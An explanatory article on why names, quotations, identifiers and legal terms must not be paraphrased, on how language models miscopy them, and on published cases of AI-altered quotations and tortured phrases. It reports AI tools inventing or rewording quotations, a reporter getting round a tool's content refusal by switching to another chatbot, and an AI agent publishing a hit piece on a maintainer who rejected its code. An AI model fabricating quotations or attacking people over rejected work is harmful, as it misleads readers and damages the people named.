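# Teaching Language Models Which Words Must Never Be Paraphrased

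## Which words cannot be swapped for others, and what copying asks of a model

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by repeatedly making such predictions. People use these models to rewrite letters, shorten reports and translate manuals. Most words can change in these tasks as long as the meaning stays the same, but some cannot. A model that polishes a tenancy agreement can change "start" to "begin", but if it changes one digit of the landlord's account number, the rent won't reach the landlord. A *span* is any continuous stretch of text, from one character to several paragraphs, and a *protected span* is one that a rewrite, summary or translation may not reword. A person or model must copy it, convert it by a fixed rule, or replace it with a prescribed term.

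### Why some words resist paraphrase

*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) defines a paraphrase as a piece of language, from a phrase to a whole document, that has the same meaning as another but may differ in words and structure. Definitions differ on how close the meanings must be. Some of those collected in *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* (2024) require only roughly the same meaning, and looser ones count two sentences as paraphrases if they appear in similar contexts. Loose definitions are risky for names, because "New York" and "Beijing" often appear in similar contexts.

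Synonyms work because two words can describe the same thing. A name mostly identifies one person or place rather than describing it, so even the most similar name refers to a different one. Identifiers such as serial numbers, web addresses and API keys (strings that programs present to gain access to a service) must match exactly, because computers compare them character by character.

Replacing a quoted word with a synonym can make a true sentence false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) gives the example "'Bachelor' has eight letters", which becomes false if "unmarried man" replaces "bachelor". Someone who quotes a speaker directly makes a claim about the words the speaker used, while someone who reports the speech indirectly vouches only for its content and may rephrase it. Newspapers mix the two by putting a few quoted words inside a reported sentence, and then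 only the quoted words must stay unchanged. The encyclopedia's example is a 2004 *New York Times* story about a badly drafted law, under which offenders should be fined or go to prison for at least ten years "and both". An appeals court held that the phrase made no sense. A rewrite that corrected it to "or both" would remove the mistake that the court ruled on.

Legal and technical terms have meanings that were fixed in advance. The European Union's *Joint Practical Guide*, a manual for people who draft EU legislation, tells them to use one term for each concept throughout an act and across related acts, because a reader may assume that a new word means a new concept. The guide also warns against terms too closely tied to one country's law. The French *faute* has no direct equivalent in English or German law, so translating it with the nearest everyday word changes the rule.

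A copying error that stops code from running is better than one that doesn't, because somebody notices it. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (Haque, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of allowlists, the lists of users or addresses that a system lets in. If a model leaves out one entry while copying such a list into a program, the program still runs, but with a different security policy and no error message.

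Which words must stay depends on what the user wants, so a list of word types can't settle it. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Change Me! User-Controllable Selective Paraphrase Generation*, compare a search for cheap hotels in New York with one for cheap lodging in Beijing. A program that only sorts questions by intent can treat the two as alike, but the city matters to someone who needs a bed in New York. Someone browsing for holidays in the South of France may be glad of a suggestion about the Italian Riviera, so in that case the place name can change. Words other than names can also need protection. In the hotel search, "cheap" must not become "expensive", although some similarity scores rate the two as close. They conclude that the user usually knows which words have to stay and should be able to mark them.

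Translation software has had a way to mark words that should stay unchanged for years. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for the web, publishes a set of tags for this. An author can tag a single item, such as an e-mail address or the borrowed phrase "faux pas", or set one rule for every piece of code on a page. The specification's example of a page-wide rule makes an exception for the code value "warning", which should be translated into the reader's language.

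### Copy, convert, or use the prescribed term

Web addresses, account numbers, code and untranslated quotations must be copied exactly. The natural score for these is *exact match*, under which an output is right only if every character matches the source span.

Units, dates, number formats and many names need to be converted by a rule. The error catalogue of W3C's *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Community Group*, a draft list of more than a hundred kinds of translation error, includes examples. The English 123,456 should become 123.456 in German, 100,000 should become 1,00,000 in a text for India, and a French text should not use feet or Fahrenheit. Hungarian puts the family name first, so an English translation swaps the order. Names also change script, for instance from Latin to Cyrillic, and take case endings in languages such as Polish and Finnish. Once the rule is known, the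 writer has little or no choice. But an exact match against the source would mark every correct conversion as an error, so scorers need to know the type of span first.

A *glossary term* has one prescribed form or translation, which the writer takes from a list. If a company's list has "USB memory stick", then "USB flash drive" is an error under MQM, even though readers would understand it. Titles of laws also have prescribed forms. The EU adopts its general acts in all its official languages, so an official German title already exists and the translator looks it up. The full title consists of the type of act, a number with the year, the institution that adopted it, the date and the subject.

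The same words can need different treatment in different tasks. A quotation that an English rewrite must copy is normally translated in a German version. If a published translation of the quoted book exists, the client may prescribe it, and the translator must then use its wording, as with a glossary term. MQM lists it as an error when quotations follow the 1943 edition but the instructions named the 1957 edition.

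### One paragraph, three tasks

Here is an invented notice with eight protected spans.

> On 3 April 2026 Marta Lindgren, safety chief at a pump maker, told dealers to stop selling the HX-4410B. Its relief valve can jam above 185 °F. "We don't trust that valve," Lindgren said. Owners should run `pumpctl lock --all`. The company has reported the fault under Regulation (EU) 2023/988 on general product safety.

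| Span | Rewrite in English | Summary in English | Translation into German |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2026 | copy, or "April 3, 2026" for American readers | copy, shorten to "April 2026", or drop | 3. April 2026 |
| Marta Lindgren | copy | copy, shorten to "Lindgren", or drop | copy |
| HX-4410B | copy | copy or drop | copy |
| 185 °F | copy, or 85 °C for European readers | same as rewrite, or drop | 85 °C |
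| relief valve | keep the term | keep the term or drop | the company's listed term, say "Sicherheitsventil" |
| "We don't trust that valve" | copy | copy, report without quotation marks, or drop | translate closely |
| `pumpctl lock --all` | copy | copy or drop | copy |
| Regulation (EU) 2023/988 on general product safety | copy | copy, shorten to the number, or drop | Verordnung (EU) 2023/988 über die allgemeine Produktsicherheit |

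The words between the spans are free. "Told dealers to stop selling" may become "halted sales of", and the sentences may change places.

A fair summary could read: "A pump maker has halted sales of the HX-4410B, whose relief valve can jam above 185 °F." It keeps three of the eight spans, and nothing in it is false. Without the final "B", the model number may well refer to a different pump that dealers can still sell. A summary may drop a protected span but may not alter it. A translation should carry everything over, so dropping a span is also an error there. MQM lists omission and mistranslation as separate errors.

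Leaving words out alters the meaning if the remaining sentence is no longer true to the source. A summary that drops "above 185 °F" implies that the valve can jam at any temperature, which the notice never claimed. In a similar case, which MQM classifies as mistranslation, a translation drops the "not" from a warning against doses greater than 200 mg. Researchers use *faithfulness* to mean that an output says nothing its source does not support. This is different from exact match, so a careful paraphrase of a contract clause may be faithful and score zero on exact match, and a sentence can copy a temperature perfectly but misuse it.

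### Two ways to lose a span

A model rewriting the notice might change "relief valve" to "safety valve" and have Lindgren say, still inside quotation marks, "We have no confidence in that valve." Both phrases read well, but each is a *recognition failure*, in which the model does not treat a span as protected and rewords or translates it. The altered quotations that have appeared in the press are largely of this type. There is no stylistic reason to reword a serial number, so if the pump's comes out as HX-4401B, the error is more likely a *reproduction failure*, in which the model tries to copy the span but gets characters or boundaries wrong.

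People also fail to recognize wording that must be copied. The EU guide asks drafters to flag any passage taken from an existing law, because translators are likely to mistake an unmarked quotation for ordinary text and translate it freely, perhaps differently in each language. They could easily copy the official wording if they knew the passage was a quotation.

A single output does not always show which failure produced it. If a model writes "or both" where the source has "and both", the change might be a deliberate edit or a copying slip. One way to find out is to mark the span, or tell the model to repeat it word for word, and see whether the error persists. If the error disappears, the model had failed to recognize that the wording must be kept, and better marking may be enough to fix the problem. An error that persists requires a fix to the copying itself.

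### Tokens, decoding and the odds of a perfect copy

An ordinary language model reads and writes *tokens*, units that are often pieces of words. A common word may be one token, but a string like HX-4410B splits into several, perhaps "HX", "-", "441", "0" and "B", and the split differs from model to model. The model has no equivalent of a word processor's copy and paste, which moves stored characters from one place to another however long the passage is.

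The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and turns the scores into probabilities. *Decoding* is the step-by-step choice of output tokens from these probabilities. The decoder, the program that makes the choice, may always take the most probable token or may draw one at random according to the probabilities. It appends the token to the text, and the cycle repeats. To copy a span from the source, the model goes through this cycle for each token. The source stays in the model's context, and parts of the network called attention heads have learned to find what came next in it, but the model still has to predict each token and can get it wrong.

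Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, reduce copying to its simplest form. The model sees a source of *L* tokens and the first *k* of them already copied. If *k* is less than *L*, the correct output is source token *k* + 1, and if *k* equals *L*, it is the end marker. A perfect copy therefore takes *L* + 1 correct decisions. The last decision differs from the others because the source text may well continue past those *L* tokens, and the model has to stop copying it.

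Both kinds of decision go wrong in practice. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had models copy random keys and passages from contracts, scientific articles and code. Some copies had wrong tokens in the middle of a span, and others ran past its end. In one key, the model wrote "Ipv" where the source had "IPv", though the text on either side was correct. The decoder always took the top-scoring token, so random sampling did not cause the error; the wrong token had scored slightly higher than the right one. In another case, the model was supposed to extract a whole laboratory procedure but stopped after the first sentence, at a full stop that looked like an ending.

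Even small error rates add up over a long span. If a model gets each token wrong with probability ε, and errors are independent, the chance of copying a span of *T* tokens perfectly is (1 − ε)^*T*. At 99.9% accuracy per token, a span of 300 tokens, roughly a long contract clause, is perfect about 74% of the time. At 99.99% accuracy, the chance is about 97%. At 99%, which would be a good score on most tests, it is about 5%. To get 99 clauses in 100 right, the model can make only about one error per 30,000 tokens. Each short span is more likely to be copied correctly, but a report with forty names and figures of eight tokens each contains 320 protected tokens, so the chance that all forty are correct is slightly lower than for the clause.

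The formula assumes that every token is equally hard to copy, which is not true. Zhang, Gao and colleagues found that models score most correctly copied tokens far above the alternatives, and that errors concentrate in the few places where the margin is small. Suppose a model is certain to copy 299 tokens of a 300-token span correctly and has a 50% chance on the other one. Its average accuracy is above 99.8%, from which the formula predicts a perfect copy about 61% of the time, but the true rate is 50%. When errors cluster in the same spans, the formula instead underestimates the rate of perfect copies, because exact match counts a span with twenty wrong tokens the same as a span with one.

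In one experiment, longer lists reduced copying accuracy more than independent errors would predict. Haque and colleagues gave eleven openly available models lists of 100, 300 or 500 numbers, each with twenty decimal places, and asked for a Python program containing all of them. Digits are hard to copy because the surrounding digits don't reveal a mistake, whereas grammar and meaning help a model keep a sentence correct. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b copied the 100-number lists perfectly in all of its roughly 200 runs, so it very probably miscopied fewer than one number in 6,000. At that rate, with independent errors, it should have copied more than nine in ten of the 300-number lists perfectly. However, no model copied a 300-number list perfectly in 2,200 attempts. Limits on output length may explain some of the drop, which Haque and colleagues suspected but could not confirm, so the result is weak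 evidence about miscopied digits but better evidence that performance on a short test does not predict performance on a long one.

How accurately a model copies a span also depends on what the span contains. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, built strings of 1,000 symbols by repeating a short block and then changing some symbols at random. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, all leading models in mid-2026, copied less accurately when more of the repetition was left intact. Guo and colleagues similarly found that frontier models reproduced random strings almost flawlessly but continued too long or stopped early when copying long runs of one letter. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, might turn 300 letters *b* into 75 identical tokens "bbbb". The text just before the cursor is then the same after the 74th token as after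 the 50th, so the model needs another way to track its position in the run. Ordinary documents also contain repetitive stretches, such as columns of zeros and instrument readings that rise and fall in a regular cycle.

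## Published cases: quotations that came back reworded

Researchers catch copying errors in random keys and long number lists because they compare every copy with its source. Nobody does that for most quotations in newspapers, books and court filings. The false ones we know about were found because a reader, an opponent or a judge looked up the original.

### The Ars Technica retraction

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python plotting library matplotlib, rejected a code change from an account that he identified as an AI agent. A post attacking him by name then appeared on the agent's website, and Shambaugh wrote about it on his blog. On 13 February the technology site Ars Technica ran an article about the incident by Benj Edwards, its senior AI reporter, and Kyle Orland. The article linked to his blog and quoted from it.

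Edwards later explained where the quotations came from in a statement that appears in full in Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI*. He had a draft from Thursday and wanted to add material from a new post of Shambaugh's. He tried to extract verbatim passages for his outline with an experimental tool built on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The tool refused because the post described harassment, which triggered content restrictions. Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why and came away with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's sentences. He put the paraphrase in his outline notes and then in the article, in quotation marks. He was working from bed with COVID and a fever, and he did not compare the notes with the post. He wrote that Orland had trusted him to supply accurate quotes. The post was only a couple of pages long, as Aftermath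 points out, so the comparison would have taken minutes.

Shambaugh read the article and found quotations attributed to him that he had not written. One had him warn that false content "can become part of a persistent public record". Another, which appears in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, had him predict that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". Ars Technica pulled the article the same Friday, at Edwards's request. On Sunday, editor-in-chief Ken Fisher wrote in the site's *Editor’s Note* (2026) that the article had contained "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool" and that a review of recent work had found no others. The site apologised to Shambaugh and later fired Edwards, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026).

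Edwards described a paraphrase and Fisher a fabrication, which suggest different errors. Shambaugh offered a third explanation in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. His blog blocks AI programs from reading it, so he guessed that a chatbot had failed to open the page and made up plausible quotes. Edwards's account is better evidence because he was there and Shambaugh was guessing. The content also fits a paraphrase. In the same post, written after the article, Shambaugh argued that one person with a hundred agents could gather information and post defamatory material about thousands of people. One of the false quotations makes much the same point about agents that research individuals and publish at scale.

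It is harder to say whether the model did anything wrong. Edwards had asked ChatGPT why another tool refused a text, and an answer to that would ordinarily include some paraphrase. ChatGPT committed a recognition failure if it put quotation marks around its own sentences, but not if Edwards added them later, when he mistook his notes for extracts. His statement describes the exchange but doesn't reproduce it, so we can't tell from it which happened.

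### A summary with quotation marks, and a manuscript that software "fixed"

On 14 April 2026 *The New York Times* quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party, as calling members of parliament who had switched parties "turncoats" in a March speech. According to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*, the remark ran on page A7 and stayed online until 1 May, when the paper replaced it with words from a speech he gave in April. In a correction that Willison (2026) reproduces, the editors described the remark as an AI-generated summary of Poilievre's views that AI "rendered as a quotation". They added that he had not used "turncoats" in the April speech and that the reporter should have checked the tool's output.

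If the editors' description is right, the software added the quotation marks here. A summary may reword its source freely, and readers would have had no reason to object to this one without the marks, which presented its wording as Poilievre's own.

The writer Steven Rosenbaum believes that AI altered quotations already in his manuscript. His book *The Future of Truth*, about AI's effect on what people believe, came out in May 2026. Within days Ben Mullin, a media reporter at the *Times*, asked him for the source of a quotation from an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) reports that 26 quotations did not hold up. He had used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language, and had disclosed this in the acknowledgments. During editing, he writes, the AI "fixed" some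 of the quotes. One of the 26 was a sentence attributed to the technology journalist Kara Swisher, who had never said it. For the new edition he quoted her correctly and confirmed the wording with her.

That explanation is plausible, because a request to refine a chapter's language covers its quotations unless the user excludes them. But the author reconstructed it after the fact and has a reputation to repair, and it can't account for every kind of bad quotation. Polishing a real sentence leaves some resemblance to it, whereas a sentence that Swisher "never said" could have been heavily reworded or invented.

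The book had gone through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Rosenbaum noticed web addresses that led nowhere and false DOIs, the identifiers that publishers give to articles. Anyone who clicks on a wrong address can see the error, but a wrong quotation is harder to notice because it reads as smoothly as an accurate one, and often more smoothly.

### Real cases, false quotations

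Legal briefs, the written arguments that lawyers file with a court, quote earlier decisions word for word, and anyone with access to a law library can check the quotations. In *Noland v. Land* (2025), an employment case, the California Court of Appeal found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated, as were many more in the reply brief.

All but a few of the cited cases exist, so a program that only checked whether each case was real would have passed most of the false quotations. One quotation, on when a party may ask a second time for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial), was attributed to specific pages of *Schimmel v. Levin*, a real 2011 decision that never mentions summary judgment. Another, condemning "frivolous litigation tactics", was attributed to a 1989 decision that contains neither "frivolous" nor "tactics".

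The lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, told the court that he wrote the first drafts himself, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT, and checked the result for errors with other AI platforms. He did not read the enhanced briefs before filing them. He also acknowledged relying on AI to support his citations, so the false quotations may have entered during the enhancement or at another stage. The other AI platforms did not flag them, and neither did the opposing lawyers, who seem to have learned of the problem only when the court ordered Mostafavi to explain himself. The court fined him $10,000, told him to give his client a copy of the opinion, and had its clerk send one to the State Bar.

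A similar case reached Delaware's Court of Chancery in 2026. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes the brief in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees. Richard Rollo, who chaired his firm's subcommittee on AI, had used a version of the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft and condense arguments. He left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal and filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself. In January the opposing side told the court that the brief contained made-up quotations. Rollo admitted the next day that he had revised it with AI, and filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the sentences. The opposing side replied that the brief still misdescribed the cases. The judge, Lori Will, ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 personally.

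Removing the quotation marks would have fixed the sentences if they had been fair paraphrases. This suggests a way to tell a reworded statement from an invented one, which is to remove the marks and check whether the source supports what is left. The Delaware sentences failed this test, and so does the one that Mostafavi's brief attributed to *Schimmel*. An accurate paraphrase of Shambaugh's post would pass.

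Reworded and invented quotations need different remedies. A reworded quotation is a damaged protected span, and the original sentence can be put back. An invented quotation has no original text to protect or restore, so the output is unfaithful to the source and any argument that relied on the quotation fails too. Telling a model to leave quotations alone can prevent rewording but not invention. Comparing the quotations with the source, by a person or a program, catches both errors.

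Published incidents show that these errors occur and get past reporters, editors, lawyers and other software, but they cannot be used to estimate how often this happens. No one knows how many quotations reporters and lawyers took from chatbots in the same months without mishap, or how many false ones nobody has checked. The known cases also overrepresent people who read their own coverage, such as Shambaugh, and organisations that publish corrections. Lists of incidents do not help much either. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of newsroom mishaps for the trade magazine *Press Gazette*, mixes the Poilievre quotation with invented freelancers and articles that writers drafted or edited with AI against house rules.

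Incidents are also a poor guide to cause, because the account usually comes from the person at fault. Brinsa describes a US Justice Department lawyer who blamed fabricated quotations on filing a draft by mistake. The department's investigators found that he had knowingly left out his use of an AI platform. Edwards's account harmed him more than it excused him, which makes it more believable, but it too rests on his word.

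### Audits by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union

An audit can measure how often AI assistants misquote, because the auditors ask every system the same questions and count the good answers as well as the bad. The BBC ran the first large audit of news quotations. Owen (2025) reports that the BBC opened its website to four AI assistants, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity, and asked them about the news with an instruction to use BBC articles where possible. BBC journalists who knew each topic reviewed the answers. Of the quotations that the assistants drew from BBC articles, 13% either differed from the original or did not appear in the cited article.

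The second audit, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), was much larger. It was a project of the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In it, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 shared questions to the free versions of the same four assistants, in 14 languages, between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The questions came from real searches, such as "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?", and each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Broadcasters that normally block AI programs lifted the block for the test. The 2,709 answers to the shared questions were rated by 271 journalists, who did not know which assistant had written each one.

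For quotations, they judged whether the words matched the cited source and whether the answer named the right speaker. They counted only answers that contained a direct quotation. An issue was "significant" if it materially affected the accuracy of the quotations, and "some issues" covered smaller faults.

| Assistant | Answers with a quotation | Significant issues | Some issues | No issues | Don't know |
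|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 262 | 28 (11%) | 65 | 158 | 11 |
| Copilot | 190 | 8 (4%) | 43 | 134 | 5 |
| Gemini | 290 | 59 (20%) | 103 | 99 | 29 |
| Perplexity | 311 | 33 (11%) | 80 | 192 | 6 |
| All four | 1,053 | 128 (12%) | 291 | 583 | 51 |

The EBU and BBC put forward the 12% figure in the last row. It is too lenient for exact copying, because a quotation can differ from its source in several words without misleading anyone. If smaller faults also count, 40% of the answers with a quotation had a faulty one, and only a third of Gemini's were free of faults.

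The 12% can't be compared directly with the BBC's earlier 13%, because the first audit counted quotations and the second counted answers, each of which may hold several. If every answer had three quotations and faults occurred independently, 12% of answers would correspond to about 4% of quotations, and 40% of answers to about 16%. Depending on which faults count, the same data could show a large improvement or a slight decline. The first audit also used paid versions of three of the assistants, while the second used free ones.

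In the second audit, Perplexity was asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham and misquoted Sharon Graham, the head of the Unite union. The BBC article it cited quoted her as saying that her members could not afford "savage pay cuts" of up to £8,000 "with no mitigation". In Perplexity's version, they could not "withstand drastic pay reductions" of up to £8,000 "without any compensation". Perplexity kept the figure but replaced nearly every word that had a synonym, and changing "savage" to "drastic" removed Graham's anger. The same answer contained two more quotations, attributed to the union and the city council, that appear in neither of the cited articles and that the evaluators could not find anywhere else. Readers had no way to tell the reworded quotation from the invented ones.

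Gemini made subtler changes to a presenter's words on a satirical French radio programme. The presenter had said "c'était pas", the clipped spoken form of "it wasn't". Gemini wrote "ce n'est pas", which is correct written French but in the present tense, and added "non, non" at the end. Human transcribers also tidy speech, but they are not supposed to add words.

Some changes reverse or shift the meaning. A German article quoted the European Parliament as saying that the criteria for joining the EU "are not up for negotiation". Perplexity changed the end of the quotation to say that the criteria were "unmet", which is a judgement on Turkey rather than a statement about the rules.

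A model can also misquote someone by putting the quotation marks in the wrong place. Justin Trudeau had called the American tariffs "a very stupid thing to do", and several news outlets wrote that he had denounced a "stupid" trade war. ChatGPT quoted him as saying "stupid trade war". The evaluator at Radio-Canada thought the press reports were the likely source. If so, the model kept the wording of the reports but extended the quotation marks to include "trade war", which was the journalists' phrase.

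Checking quotations for an exact match would not have caught every error. ChatGPT copied the phrase "balanced and fair" correctly from an article on Ukraine's minerals deal but attributed it to President Zelensky instead of his economy minister, who had said it. The EBU and BBC gave altered, invented and misattributed quotations a single rating, so their totals do not show how common each type is.

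Unlike the incidents, the audits control for the user's prompt by giving every assistant the same one. The errors can therefore be attributed to the product, but not to a particular part of it. The assistants search the web before answering, and the answers and links the auditors saved don't show how much of each article the model had in its context. If it had the whole article, it failed to recognise the quotation or reproduce it exactly. If it had only a search extract, the original wording may not have been there to copy.

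The rate also applies only to the kind of prompt the broadcasters used. They asked questions about the news and let the assistants decide whether to quote anyone. A chatbot could do much better than 12% if a reporter pasted in an article and told it to copy the best lines, and much worse if someone gave it a draft to polish, as Mostafavi did.

The figures are also becoming outdated. ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-4o during the audit, but OpenAI had replaced that model with GPT-5 by the time the EBU and BBC published in October 2025. In July 2026 the EBU called for enforceable accountability from AI companies at a United Nations side event in Geneva, and Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still used the figures from the 2025 audit.

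## Published cases: technical terms, names and doses that were altered

An altered technical term can be so odd that a reader spots it without seeing any source, whereas a reworded quotation usually reads well, so few people think to check it. In *Tortured phrases*, Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) collected such terms from published scientific articles, including "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence, "gullible Bayes" for naive Bayes (a simple classification method), and "flag to clamor" for signal to noise. They used the name *tortured phrases* for strange wordings that replace a field's established terms.

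### How the phrases came to light

The researchers found the first examples by chance while reviewing recent papers. They worked out which standard term each phrase had replaced, and used the phrases they knew to find others. In May 2021 they searched for 30 phrases in Dimensions, a search engine for academic literature. Elsevier's *Microprocessors and Microsystems* had the most matches. Its median time from submission to acceptance had dropped from 108 days in early 2020 to 25 in early 2021, and the researchers estimated that it had accepted around 500 questionable articles.

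Cabanac and colleagues traced the wording to Spinbot, a free website that rewrites up to 10,000 characters at a time by replacing words with synonyms. When they entered the standard terms from their list, it returned the tortured phrases, changing "artificial intelligence" to "counterfeit consciousness" on one run and "man-made brainpower" on another. People use such programs, called spinners, to get copied text past plagiarism detectors, which look for matching strings of words.

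A spinner replaces words one at a time, so it can destroy the meaning of a technical term. "Arbitrary" is a fair synonym for "random", and "timberland" for "forest", but no statistician would recognise "arbitrary timberland" as a random forest, a statistical method that combines many decision trees. Spinbot also sometimes gets the part of speech wrong. It turned "random access" into "arbitrary get right of passage to", as if "access" were a verb. These errors occur because the program doesn't recognise technical terms and treats them like any other words. The words it replaces vary from run to run, and on one run it returned a whole proverb unchanged.

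Clausse, Badalova and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences*, ran 135 abbreviated names and terms from two social science vocabularies through Spinbot, which altered 121 of them, about nine in ten. The abbreviation tends to stay the same, which produces mismatches such as "World Exchange Association (WTO)". A program can search for these mismatches, but it raises many false alarms. For example, "National Centre for Scientific Research (CNRS)" is normal usage, but the initials don't match because the name is in English and the abbreviation is French.

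Paraphrasing also tends to leave numbers unchanged. One article in the 2021 collection contains a garbled version of another paper's abstract, which reported how accurately a program sorted Turkish tweets. All five percentages are correct to the second decimal place. However, the telecom sector became "correspondence", and the rewritten sentence runs the overall score of 74.60% into the 63.68% for retail, so readers can't tell which figure is the overall score. The same article expands CNN, the abbreviation for convolutional neural network, as "Cable News Network".

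### Twenty thousand flagged papers

Cabanac's group now runs a public website, the Problematic Paper Screener, that searches the literature for known phrases. The latest full count, in Swart, Fraisier-Vannier and Cabanac's *Tortured Phrases as a Sign of Possible Misconduct in Proceedings*, is 20,066 flagged articles from 2005 to 2024, from 344 publishers. Publishers have been slow to act. When Clausse and colleagues wrote in early 2025, publishers had retracted about 2,900 of the 18,582 articles flagged by then. More retractions have followed, and by early October 2026 IOP Publishing had retracted nearly 100 conference papers, including one that called smart grids "savvy lattices" (Retraction Watch, *‘Cerebral torment’*, 2026).

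The number of articles counted depends on the threshold. IRIT's *‘Tortured Phrases’ Detector*, the page where the Toulouse laboratory publishes the results, counts an article if it contains five listed phrases or one unmistakable one, such as "sign to clamor". Only 3% of the articles with at least one listed phrase qualify. The strict threshold makes sense because the list includes phrases that honest authors also use. IRIT's *Fingerprints used to Screen the Scientific Literature* lists 35,803 hits for "activity unit" and nearly 20,000 for "malignant growth" in papers that also mention cancer.

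The screener also misses papers, because it can find only phrases that somebody has already listed. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) reports tortured phrases in 2 of the 101 papers sampled. The screener found only nine more among the 7,375 papers in the original search. Two cases are too few for a firm rate, and the audit's estimate ranges from 0.2% to 7%.

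### Did language models change the pattern?

Publishers have blamed language models for tortured phrases. Retraction Watch's *Correction to a retraction highlights tortured phrases have been around longer* describes an article on detecting plaque in coronary arteries that used "cardiovascular breakdown" for heart failure and "attractive resonance" for magnetic resonance. When Sage retracted the article in 2025, it said in the notice that such phrases can indicate the use of a large language model. Cabanac objected that the article came out nine months before ChatGPT, that Spinbot reproduced its phrases, and that his group had tried and failed to get tortured phrases from language models. Sage corrected the notice in January 2026.

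In text about machine learning, a language model gives "forest" a far higher probability than "timberland" after "random". *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature* (2024) uses such predictions to flag phrases that don't belong. Its detector found 87% of the tortured phrases, but about four in ten of its flags were wrong, so an expert still has to check them.

Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues report in *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector* that flagged articles were most numerous in 2020–2022. The later decline would fit a switch from spinners to chatbots, though tighter screening by publishers could also explain it. Any switch was incomplete, since Swart and colleagues found nonsensical text in 260 of the 324 papers from one engineering conference in January 2024, with an average of 11 tortured phrases each.

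Newer tools make errors that are harder to see. A *humanizer* is a program that rewords AI-written text to seem human-written. In Tom's Guide's *I tested popular AI humanizers*, one of them changed "15,000 years" to "centuries", and the tester had similar trouble with benchmark scores and version numbers. A list of strange phrases would not catch "centuries", because it is an ordinary word and not strictly false. Perplexity's rewording of a union leader's "savage pay cuts" as "drastic pay reductions" also reads naturally. So a fall in tortured phrases would be weak evidence that software now leaves protected wording alone.

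### "Shall", "may" and defined terms

In a contract, changing "the tenant shall repair the roof" to "the tenant may repair the roof" turns a duty into permission. "Should" can't replace "shall" because it can be read as advice. "Must" usually can, and many guides to plain legal writing prefer it, but then the writer has to change every "shall" that imposes a duty. If clause 3 uses "must" and clause 9 still uses "shall", a lawyer can argue that the parties meant two different things.

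A defined term is a word that the contract itself gives a meaning. For example, a lease might say that "Equipment" means the pumps listed in Schedule 1, and a later clause might require the tenant to insure the Equipment. If an editor changed the later clause to "machinery" to avoid repetition, it would be unclear whether the tenant also had to insure a crane. The capital letter matters too, since "equipment" in lower case may mean equipment in general. The EU's drafting guide requires one term per concept to avoid the same kind of ambiguity.

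Technical terms are at particular risk when a user asks for plain language, because the user wants the hard words replaced. If two borrowers are "jointly and severally liable" for a loan, the lender can demand the full amount from either of them. Most readers would take "You share responsibility for the loan" to mean that each owes half. "Each of you can be made to repay the whole loan" is just as plain and keeps the rule. A leaflet for borrowers can therefore replace the phrase as long as it preserves the legal effect, but in the contract itself the phrase is best left unchanged.

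General similarity measures were not designed for this distinction. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), which deals with simplified French legal text, therefore assesses legal meaning in its own right and used human annotators to judge machine-written versions. A lawyer checking such a version would do well to go through the original clause by clause and see whether each duty, permission, deadline and defined term is still there, because an overall quality score would hide a single "may" that ought to be "must".

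### Names that are also words

Text spinners damage names as well as technical terms. A reference list that Cabanac and colleagues examined credits one article to "W. Melody, W. Tune, W. Song", which looks like the surname Song and two of its synonyms. That error does little harm, but a wrong name in an asylum application can matter a great deal.

The reports about asylum cases go back to a few pieces of journalism from 2023. The first, by Andrew Deck of the technology news site Rest of World, covered Afghan applicants to the United States. *AI Translation is Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims* (Hult, 2023) relayed its central warning to a mailing list for linguists. The warning came from Ariel Koren, the founder of Respond Crisis Translation, a collective of human translators, who said that applications frequently run into trouble over "small technicalities". Deck told PBS the backlog stood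 at 1.6 million applications in December 2022. Officials presented machine translation as a way to speed things up, and Deck's reporting suggested it was also a way to save money.

The claim that software had translated names as months of the year appeared in September 2023. The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, published it on the 21st in *AI’s ‘insane’ translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases* (2023), and the Taipei Times (2023) printed the same text two days later. Respond Crisis Translation's *Respond Blog* credits the story to Context, a Reuters news site, so these are all the same report. Its main source is Koren, whose group had translated more than 13,000 asylum applications and who spoke of "countless examples" of such errors.

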